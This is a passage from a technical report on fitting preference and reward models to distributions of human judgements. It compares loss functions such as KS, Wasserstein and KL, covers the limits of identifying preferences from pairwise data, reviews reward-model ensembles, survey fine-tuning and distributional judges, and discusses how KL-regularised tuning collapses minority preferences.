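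The KS distance does not have this property. It uses the absolute gap |q − p̂|, and the prediction that minimises the average absolute gap is the median of the recorded shares, not their mean. Suppose one person answers each question, and 20 per cent of people would give the minority answer. Predicting a minority of zero gives an average KS distance of 0.20, while the correct prediction gives 0.32. A model trained on this average would drop the minority completely, even with unlimited questions and perfect optimisation. It would also do so, though narrowly, with three annotators per question, and it would drop a 10 per cent minority with up to six.

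A distance that guards against missing modes when the sample is large can cause missing modes when each sample is tiny. Squaring the gaps fixes this because the noise then adds only a constant. The squared energy distance works the same way for ratings. Another remedy is to pool the answers to many questions before computing the distance, but pooling can hide other errors.

### Many questions

Suppose 90 per cent of people answer yes to one question and 10 per cent answer yes to another. A model that predicts 50 per cent for both matches the pooled answers exactly, because half of all answers are yes. The pooled KS distance is therefore zero, although the distance on each question is 0.4. The generators in the previous section passed an average coverage test because their errors cancelled across inputs in the same way.

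Computing the distance for each question and then averaging gives the correct value of 0.4 here. But an average of 0.02 over 100 questions could still mean that the model is completely wrong on two of them and right on the rest. Only keeping the largest distance small protects the minority on every question, and that maximum is very noisy when panels are small.

In one experiment, Maier and colleagues left out the age, income and other details of the consumers that Gemini 2.0 Flash was supposed to play. The average KS distance improved from 0.20 with those details to 0.09 without them, but the model became much worse at predicting which products people liked more. The researchers measured this by correlating the model's average rating for each product with the human average, then dividing by the correlation between two halves of the human panel. The result fell from 92 per cent with the personal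 details to 50 per cent without them.

These distances were computed separately for each product. The model could do well on each one because people rated all the products much alike, with average ratings that had a standard deviation of only 0.1 around 4.0. A KS distance of just 0.025 can be enough to shift the average on a five-point scale by 0.1, and that distance is well inside the sampling margin for 400 people. A model that gives every product the same typical answers therefore scores well, because the differences between products, which the company wanted to know, hardly affect the distance.

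Perfect predictions for each question separately don't show how people's answers go together. Suppose two questions each split a population evenly between yes and no. The people who say yes to the first might all say yes to the second, or they might all say no. Each question has the same shares in both cases, but the two populations have no combination of answers in common. If the data link each person's answers, the halfspace distance detects the difference. Half of the first population says yes to both questions, nobody in the second does, and a flat boundary can separate that combination from the other three, so the distance is 0.5. If the answers are recorded anonymously, with nothing linking those from the same person, no distance can recover how they go together.

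### Whole rankings

More information is lost for rankings. Consider three outputs, A, B and C. In a polarised population, half the people rank them ABC and the other half CBA. In an evenly mixed one, all six rankings are equally common.

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
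| Evenly mixed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every pairwise share is 50 per cent in both populations, so every distance between them on the observed comparisons, including KS and total variation, is zero. However, the total variation between their distributions of rankings is 2/3, and the polarised population has two modes while the mixed one has none. A preference model fitted to the comparisons cannot be used to determine which population they came from, however many comparisons are collected, because the distribution of rankings is not identifiable from such data.

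Asking people to pick the best of all three separates the two populations, and together with the pairwise shares it determines the share of every ranking. Those who prefer B to C either put B first or rank the outputs ABC, so

$$\Pr(ABC)=\Pr(B\succ C)-\Pr(B\text{ is best}).$$

This gives 50 per cent in the polarised population and 17 per cent in the mixed one. The other five rankings follow in the same way.

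With four or more options, even the choices from every possible set may not be enough. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, discusses an example that Fishburn published in 1998:

- In one population, half the people rank four options abcd and half rank them badc.
- In the other, half rank them abdc and half bacd.

The two populations have no ranking in common, but from any set of options, both choose each option at the same rate. Everyone ranks a and b above c and d. The choices show that half of the people prefer a to b and half prefer c to d, but not whether those who prefer a to b also prefer c to d.

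Turansick proved that when the data cover every set of options, the choices determine the distribution of rankings unless it includes two rankings with the same top group of options but different orders both within that group and below it. With four or more options, a population that includes every possible ranking always contains such a pair, so its choices can't fully determine how common each ranking is.

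The data still limit the possible mix of rankings. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (2011), Sher, Fox and colleagues showed how to compute the possible range for each share with linear programming. In the three-output example, the share that ranks the outputs ABC could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, and the share that puts B in the middle could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. But if 90 per cent prefer A to B and 90 per cent prefer B to C, at least 80 per cent must rank them ABC. Pairwise data are thus more informative about populations that largely agree than about divided ones, for which mode coverage matters most.

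### Assumptions that restore the answer

Economists often recover a unique distribution of preferences by restricting which preferences people can have, so the result is only as reliable as the restriction is accurate. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) reviews results of this kind for choices between lotteries, where the distribution is unique if everyone maximises expected utility.

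Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) applied this approach to preference models in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assumed that each output has known features, such as relevance or style, and that a person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights β that differ between people. In their model, each person chooses between two outputs with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and an extension of the formula covers choices among more than two.

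Even with this structure, pairwise comparisons cannot always distinguish between different populations. If half the people have weights β and the other half −β, their preferences are exactly opposed. For any two outputs, the formula gives σ(t) for one group and σ(−t) for the other. These add up to 1, so every comparison splits evenly, as it would in a population that cares about none of the features.

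With three options, the opposed groups no longer cancel out. Suppose the rewards of three outputs are 2, 0 and −2 for half the people and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. The two extreme outputs then receive 44 per cent of the choices each and the middle one 12 per cent, whereas each would receive a third if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues build on an earlier econometrics theorem to show that one choice among three options per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people. The result also requires that the features vary enough and that the options each person sees do not depend on that person's weights.

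This does not contradict Turansick, who allowed any ranking. The theorem relies on the assumed formula and on output features that can vary continuously, so that the data include many slightly different choices. If the true rewards are not weighted sums of the chosen features, the recovered groups may not exist.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made a single choice. An algorithm then sorted the people into types and trained a language model for each type. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons on which the best model for a type agreed with that type.

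| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options improved results for the opposed pair, where two-option data gave results close to guessing, but most of the gap to the models trained with known types remained. Identifiability guarantees an answer with unlimited data, but not with the amount a project can collect.

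Many answers from the same person can also reveal that person's weights. Two-option comparisons are enough if they vary in as many independent ways as there are features and the person's choice probability in each is known. For the high-dimensional features of a language model, this would require a very large number of answers from every person.

### Strength of preference

Finding the output with the highest average reward across people is a more modest goal than recovering the whole distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal even how outputs rank by average reward once the population contains two or more types of people.

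Two populations can choose between a pair of outputs in the same proportions and still differ in which output is better on average. Suppose 45 per cent choose output y over output x. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this share could arise if everyone prefers x by 0.2 units of reward, or if 30 per cent prefer y by 6 units and 70 per cent prefer x by 1.3. On average, x is better by 0.2 in the first population and y is better by 0.9 in the second. The formula levels off at 1, so a very strong preference adds hardly more to the share than a fairly strong one. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on combining feedback from mixed populations, likewise concludes that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

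A single reward model fitted to such a mixture ranks outputs by their Borda count, the probability that an output beats a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either alternative, so the fitted model ranks them first. A policy tuned to this ranking would favour medium summaries, which two thirds of the readers like much less than their favourite.

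The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each alternative appeared could change the ranking in 306 of them and the top answer in 136. This dependence would remain even with unlimited data.

### What an even split can mean

The examples so far assumed that every recorded choice expresses a preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, dropped that assumption and asked what one comparison reveals if some people have no preference and have to guess. They describe the population with three numbers:

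- μ is the average direction: the share that prefers the first output minus the share that prefers the second.
- τ is persistent disagreement: the variance between people in their own average answers.
- α is the share of responses that are really neither, such as a tie or a refusal.

Their theorem says that anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. Any values of τ and α fit the same data as long as

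$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

Suppose 80 per cent choose A, so μ is 0.6 and the limit on α is 0.4. The 20 per cent who choose B may all prefer it. Or 60 per cent of people may prefer A while 40 per cent have no preference and guess, with half of them picking B. In that case, the minority that a model is supposed to cover does not exist.

For an even split, μ is zero and the possibilities are widest. Three extreme populations show which extra data would tell them apart.

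| Population | Choose A | Say "neither", if allowed | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two camps with fixed views | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Asking the same person the same question twice reveals the fixed camps. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person gives conflicting answers, is exactly τ/2. Allowing people to abstain reveals α. Both changes are needed, because repeated questions alone cannot distinguish wavering from guessing, and abstentions alone cannot distinguish it from fixed camps.

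Shirali and colleagues reached the related conclusion that common estimation methods cannot recover from anonymous data how much rewards vary between types of people. An approximate correction is possible, however, with pairs of answers from the same person.

Saravanan and colleagues derive an error bound under which estimating τ for one question to within 0.2, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 880 people who answer twice and 3,500 who answer once. The bound is cautious, and large differences can be detected with fewer people, but panels of four are far too small. The result assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's views. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would look more settled than they are. Because τ is a single number, it cannot show how many camps there are or whether the same people form them on other questions.

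### Whether the answers are stable

Evidence suggests that many recorded answers would change if the annotator gave them again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

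Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harm ratings that people in PluriHarms gave to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Most judgements were fairly stable, with scores within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, the scores were more than 30 points apart, so the judgement depended heavily on the wording.

Researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt and reply were identical, and judged that 25 were "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion. In 14 others, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another. The classification rests on the researchers' reading of the content. The sample includes only inconsistent cases, so it does not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

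Random inconsistency would have little effect on an average, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that the filtered verdicts are better, and whether filtering improves a preference model remains open.

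One objection is that a richer statistical model could represent noisy choices as weak preferences. If someone chooses A three times out of four, for example, the model can give A a probability of 75 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that depend on context, but argue that it makes no sense for people who have no preference at all. This matters for a model trained on a KS distance, because it can reach a distance of zero from the recorded ratings only by reproducing the careless ones too, and a cluster of careless ratings counts as a mode like any other.

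### What people disagree about

Stable disagreement is not always a conflict of values either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

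| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between complying and refusing | 5% | 4% |
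| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

A mode in these data is more often a taste for short answers than a political or moral outlook. Some of the disagreement also needs a response other than covering every mode. If a prompt has two sensible readings, a model could ask which one the user meant. If half the annotators missed a factual error, the model should not reproduce their share of the votes. A KS distance treats these cases alike because it compares only the shares of votes, not the reasons for them.

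### When matching the shares is enough

Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many populations fit the same comparisons, so they look for any set of reward models that splits over each pair of outputs in the same proportions as the annotators, without trying to find the true population. This is enough for any decision that depends only on those proportions. For example, a system that warns users when an answer is controversial needs to know how the public divides over that answer and an alternative, but not which people are on each side.

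Many decisions depend on more than pairwise preferences. Suppose a system can show users two of the three outputs from the ranking example, and it shows A and C. Everyone in the polarised population sees their favourite, but a third of the evenly mixed population does not. If the system can show only one output and picks B, nobody in the polarised population gets their favourite or their last choice, whereas in the mixed population a third get their favourite and another third get their last choice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot settle such questions, and that answering them would require people to rank larger sets of outputs or choose the best from them.

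## Models trained to match a distribution of judgements

There are two ways to fit a preference model to a spread of opinion. A single model can predict the share of people who would give each answer, or several reward functions can rank answers differently, in the same proportions as people do. Halpern and colleagues took the second approach, without trying to identify the true population.

### Pairwise calibration

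An ensemble consists of k reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, each reward function counts as a vote for the response with the higher score. The ensemble's share for y is the total weight of its votes:

$$\hat p(x,y,y')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\big].$$

Let p* be the share of the population that prefers y. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

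$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the untuned model.

The KS distance here is |p̂ − p*|, so ε limits its mean square. If ε is 0.01, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.1, and the gap can exceed 0.3 on at most 11 per cent of pairs. A model can meet this limit without giving minorities any votes. If 90 per cent of people prefer the same response in every pair, a single reward function that always sides with them has an error of exactly 0.01.

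An ensemble of reward functions can match some populations that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot. Suppose 80 per cent of people rank three responses ABC and 20 per cent rank them CBA, so that every comparison splits 80 to 20. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the shares for A over B and B over C has a score difference of log 4 for each pair. The difference between A and C is then 2 log 4, so the model predicts that 94 per cent prefer A to C. An ensemble of two reward functions, one ranking the responses ABC with weight 0.8 and the other ranking them CBA with weight 0.2, matches all three shares.

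### Small ensembles exist but are hard to find

For one prompt with m responses, there is always a perfectly calibrated ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions, which is 46 for ten responses. However, Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the table of shares, even given the exact share for every pair.

The difficulty is that some tables of shares are impossible. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, for example, nobody can prefer C to A. A fast method for finding ensembles would also let us check quickly whether a table is possible. The possible tables form a convex set, and a fast membership test for such a set lets us minimise linear functions over it quickly. One of these functions counts how many arrows in a network point backwards under a given ranking. Finding the ranking with the fewest backward arrows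 is a classic NP-hard problem.

Approximate calibration needs few reward functions. Suppose we draw k people at random and give each person's true reward function a weight of 1/k. For any pair, the ensemble's share is then the result of a poll of k people, with an expected squared error of

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

Averaging over all pairs preserves this bound, and at least one draw must do no worse than the average. An ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, is therefore enough for an error of ε. For an error of 0.01, this means 25 reward functions, regardless of the size of the population or the number of prompts. But the argument does not show how to find them, because it starts from people's true reward functions, which nobody observes.

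A small poll can also miss a small group. A random sample of eight people has a 66 per cent chance of including nobody from a 5 per cent minority. Leaving that minority out of every comparison adds only 0.0025 to the squared error.

Halpern and colleagues also wanted to keep extreme reward functions out of the ensemble. They measured how often a reward function disagrees with a random person on a random pair. For any β of at least 2, they call it an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest possible rate plus (β + 1)√ε. They proved that outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), and that removing them leaves an error of at most

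$$\Big(\sqrt\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\beta-1}\Big)^2.$$

The guarantee is weak for ensembles of realistic size. With ε = 0.01 and β = 11, the cutoff is above 1.2, but a rate of disagreement cannot exceed 1. In well-calibrated ensembles, the rule can remove preferences that people actually hold. Suppose 95 per cent of people share one set of preferences and 5 per cent hold exactly the opposite ones. An ensemble of two reward functions, one for each group, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, is perfectly calibrated. With β = 11 the cutoff is 0.55, and the minority's reward function disagrees with a random person 95 per cent of the time, so the rule removes it. This is mode dropping by this report's definition, though it may be desirable if the minority wants something dangerous.

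### Training the ensemble

Since the exact problem is hard, Halpern and colleagues built their ensembles one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the recorded vote shares, using squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's share from the recorded share. This difference is the residual.
3. Train another reward model on the residuals, using the sigmoid of its score difference as a smooth substitute for a vote.
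4. Add it to the ensemble, choose new weights for all the models, and return to step 2.

Suppose 80 per cent prefer A and the ensemble has one model, which votes for A. The residual for A is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. A sigmoid cannot be negative, and the loss for step 3 changes if A and B swap places. The loss averaged over both orders is lowest when the sigmoid equals one half plus the residual, which is 0.3 here. The new model therefore votes for B, and weighting the first model by 0.8 and the new one by 0.2 reproduces the split.

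They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The benchmark was the best possible single reward function, one that always matches the majority's choice. Its error on a pair is the square of the minority's share. The last column of the table is a lower bound on its average error, calculated from the average majority share.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges per comparison | Average majority | Error of one reward function, at least |
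|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.137 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.068 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.058 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.026 |

On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the benchmark on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at about six. The judges in PersonalLLM were reward models, so only the other three results concern human opinion.

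The benchmark is easy to beat at predicting vote shares because it has to give every pair a share of 0 or 1. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a share in between, such as 80 per cent, but the comparison did not include one. The results therefore show that several fixed opinions describe a divided public better than one does, but not that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single probabilistic model.

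The theory offers little assurance about new data at this scale. Halpern and colleagues bounded the difference between training error and true error, apart from the constant due to small panels. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about 2.6 billion comparisons for eight reward functions, each linear in 1,000 features.

To test whether the reward models differed, each one ranked 100 responses from the same language model to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though least for Reddit TL;DR. But when the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked responses from five reward models were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in emphasis and length. Because one language model wrote all the responses, the test could not show whether the reward models would rank answers it never gave more highly.

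### Predicting the distribution directly

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early model that predicts a distribution. The model estimates the share of people who would put a response in each of six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with a judgement of harmless or harmful. Each category has a reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless to −3 for unhelpful and harmful.

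Cross-entropy doesn't account for how similar the categories are, so Li and colleagues trained on an optimal transport loss, which penalizes moving probability from one category to another by the difference between their rewards. But "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the loss. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can therefore be zero when the model predicts that everyone finds a response unhelpful but harmless and everyone actually finds it helpful but harmful.

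Three reward models were trained on the same data, each with a different loss, and Llama 2 was then tuned against each one. People compared the replies to prompts from a different dataset and picked the version trained with optimal transport 29.7 per cent of the time, the Wasserstein version 21.9 per cent, the cross-entropy version 17.8 per cent, a version tuned on an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward 17.0 per cent and the untuned model 13.6 per cent.

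This is weak evidence about the losses because it measures how much people liked the tuned models, not how accurately each reward model predicted a distribution. The "population" in the training data was a commercial language model playing different characters. The paper defines the Wasserstein distance as a root of the optimal transport cost, so the gap between the versions trained with those two losses probably reflects details of the set-up.

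### Survey answers

Opinion surveys are better training data because many people answer each question. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 3,229 Pew Research Center survey questions and the answers of 22 groups, such as Republicans or people with incomes under $30,000. Given a question and a group, the model assigns a probability to each answer. They trained it to minimise KL(P‖Q), the direction that penalises missing modes most, and measured its error by the Wasserstein distance.

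They tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other survey waves and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

| Prediction | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
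| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model did barely better than assigning every answer equal probability. Fine-tuning reduced the error by about 40 per cent, and the improvement carried over to the other survey. But the lowest error was still about three times what sampling noise alone would produce.

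The improvement also carried over to new groups. Fine-tuning the smaller model closed 47 per cent of the gap between its original error and the sampling noise for groups in the training data, and 43 per cent for groups not in the training data. Among people aged 65 and over, for example, the error fell from 0.195 to 0.115, although no age group appeared in training.

More data would probably help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues extrapolated that a dataset 25 times as large would reduce the error of another model, Mistral 7B, from 0.096 to 0.07.

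### Automated judges

Developers often use language models to rate the output of other language models. These judges usually learn to predict the most common human rating. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, 2025) instead trained judges on the full distribution of ratings. Their loss combines KL(P‖Q) with a smaller cross-entropy term for the most common rating. The table shows the KL error of a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B on held-out examples.

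| Dataset | Untrained | Trained on the most common rating | Trained on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (logical relation between sentences) | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| MNLI (the same, more varied texts) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| MT-Bench (preferred chatbot reply) | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The predicted distributions matched human judgements better, while accuracy in predicting the most common rating hardly changed. The gain was smallest on MT-Bench, the only one of the four datasets with preference data, where some comparisons have only one human verdict.

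Chen and colleagues tried to account for small panels by training against the worst distribution within a fixed radius of the recorded one. This reduced the error on SummEval from 0.64 to 0.52 but made little difference on MNLI. The largest radius they tried was 0.25, which lets the shares on a two-answer question move by up to 0.18. With five annotators and an evenly divided public, the standard error of each share is 0.22, which is more than even this radius allows.

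Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, left the judge's weights unchanged. Their method trains a small add-on that adjusts the judge's internal state at one layer, before the remaining layers turn it into a rating. For ordered ratings from 0 to K − 1, they used the ranked probability score:

$$S(Q,y)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-2}\big(F_Q(k)-\mathbf 1[y\le k]\big)^2,$$

where y is one person's rating and F_Q is the judge's CDF. Averaged over a population P, it equals the sum of the squared gaps between F_Q and F_P, plus a term that the judge cannot influence.

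Apart from that term and a factor of 2, this is the squared energy distance, which is closely related to the KS distance. If the squared gaps sum to s, the KS distance is at most √s, and the error in any one rating's share is at most √(2s). With a sum of 0.01, therefore, the model cannot have dropped any rating that more than 14 per cent of people gave.

On 14 benchmarks, the new method reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the Qwen2.5 7B judge and human ratings from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that only adjusted the judge's output reached 0.377. Part of the remaining distance is noise from small panels of raters. On ChaosNLI, which has less of this noise because each item has 100 annotations, the distance was 0.371 for the original judge, 0.214 for the best output adjustment and 0.198 for the new method. Fine-tuning like that of Chen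 and colleagues did better still, but it trained about 88 times as many parameters.

### How much the distance matters

Suh and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training Llama 2 7B on the same survey questions with either KL(P‖Q) or the Wasserstein distance. On held-out questions, the model trained with the Wasserstein distance had about the same Wasserstein error as the model trained with KL, and a higher KL error.

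The choice of target mattered much more. When they trained the same model only on each group's most common answer, its error on new Pew questions was 0.163, versus 0.106 when they trained it on the full distribution. Chen and colleagues found the same for judges. Removing the KL term, which fits the model to the full distribution, raised the error on MNLI from 0.23 to 0.78, while removing the term for the most common rating left it at 0.23.

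One reason why the distances perform alike is that several of them summarise the same numbers. On an ordered scale with a spacing of 1, let g_k be the gap between the two CDFs at answer k. Then

$$\mathrm{KS}=\max_k|g_k|,\qquad W_1=\sum_k|g_k|,\qquad s=\sum_k g_k^2.$$

This is why the KS and Wasserstein-1 distances could not separate two of the models of the divided population in the previous section. Both models give gaps of size 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the sum of squared gaps cannot separate them either.

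KL(P‖Q) differs from all three in how it treats an answer that the model has almost dropped. Suppose 10 per cent of people prefer output B, and the model gives B a probability q of 0.001. Training changes q through a score difference, with q as its sigmoid. The gradients with respect to that difference have these sizes:

| Loss | Formula | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.1 − q | 0.099 |
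| KS or Wasserstein-1 | q(1 − q) | 0.001 |
| Squared gap | 2(0.1 − q)·q(1 − q) | 0.0002 |

The gradient that raises B's probability is about a hundred times as large under KL as under KS. On scales with more answers, the gradient on each answer's score also shrinks in proportion to the answer's predicted probability, unless the loss divides by that probability, as KL does. This could explain why KL error was higher after Wasserstein training, although Suh and colleagues attributed the difference to KL's penalty on low probabilities. The shrinking gradient matters in practice because untrained language models often put nearly all their probability on one answer.

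### Reward models and public opinion

Developers normally train reward models on pairwise choices rather than distributions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested how well seven open reward models match public opinion. Each model scored every answer to a survey question, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. Alignment is 1 minus the average distance between these probabilities and the distribution of people's answers, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

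On PRISM's ratings of chatbot replies, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger Pythia model. The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of demographic group did. On Pew questions, however, the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Alignment was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Naming a group in the prompt did not reliably move the scores towards that group's opinions.

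A model can have high alignment without having learned public opinion. A reward model that gives every answer the same score predicts an even spread of answers, which would have an alignment of 0.85 with the divided population above when measured by the Wasserstein distance. The probabilities also depend on the scale of the scores, which was not fitted to survey questions because the models were trained on chatbot replies. All seven models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

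### The missing experiment

No published preference model appears to use the KS distance as its training objective. Maier and colleagues used it to evaluate predicted ratings, and the ranked probability score is a similar measure, but neither shows whether training on the KS distance protects minority opinions.

Such a test would be much simpler than training a KSGAN. A preference model outputs the probability of every answer, so its CDF is known exactly and the KS distance has a gradient almost everywhere. The test would not need a critic or a straight-through estimator, and the guarantee would not depend on how well a second network is trained.

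The experiment could use survey questions with at least 1,000 respondents each, which gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.043 for the measured KS distance. It would train copies of one language model on the same questions, each with a different loss: KL(P‖Q), total variation, Wasserstein-1, the sum of squared CDF gaps, KS, and KS with a small amount of KL. Each loss would need its own learning rate, because the gradients differ so much in size.

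Each copy should also train on smaller panels of 3, 10 or 100 respondents drawn for each question. This would test the earlier calculation that KS training drops a 20 per cent minority when only three people answer each two-option question. Wasserstein-1 should also drop the minority, since it too uses absolute gaps, but KL and the squared gaps should not.

The main measure should be the share the model predicts for minority answers on questions and groups held out from training. An answer that 5 to 20 per cent of people gave would count as dropped if the model predicted less than a tenth of its true share. Researchers should count dropped answers in the middle of the scale separately from those at the ends, where the KS guarantee is stronger. If KS training dropped fewer answers than KL training when the panels were large, that would be the first direct evidence for using KS in preference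 models. The gradients above suggest that KS training would drop more, at least without some KL in the loss.

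## What optimising against a preference model does to diversity

Even if a preference model matches the distribution of human judgements exactly, a policy tuned against it can give the same answer almost every time, because the usual tuning step does not train the policy to reproduce the split of opinion behind the scores.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers rarely maximise the average score alone. They usually subtract a penalty that keeps the policy π close to a reference policy π₀, which is the model as it was before this step. For a single prompt, the objective is

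$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where r(y) is the score of output y and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, reweight the reference by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

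$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. Tuning therefore fits the policy to a target distribution, the reweighted reference, rather than to the judgement distribution.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. The answers' Bradley-Terry scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, so tuning multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the optimal policy returns A when these are the only two answers.

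| β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 60% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 61% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With β = 0.1 and an even reference, the preference model's KS distance from people's answers is zero, but the policy's is 0.38. With β = 1, the policy matches the public only if the reference is even. If the reference already matched the public, the policy would move to 69 per cent, because the same preference would enter the optimum twice, through the reference and through the preference model.

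### Preference collapse and preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They stress that this happens even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not prevent it. Stopping training early does not remove the bias either, because the objective has the wrong optimum.

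Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term R that depends on the probability of each output. They wanted the optimal policy to give each output a probability proportional to e^r, which for two answers reproduces the Bradley-Terry shares. They ask for this only on prompts that have no single correct answer. With k possible outputs, the policy maximises the sum of π_i(r_i + R(π_i)), and at the optimum

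$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}.$$

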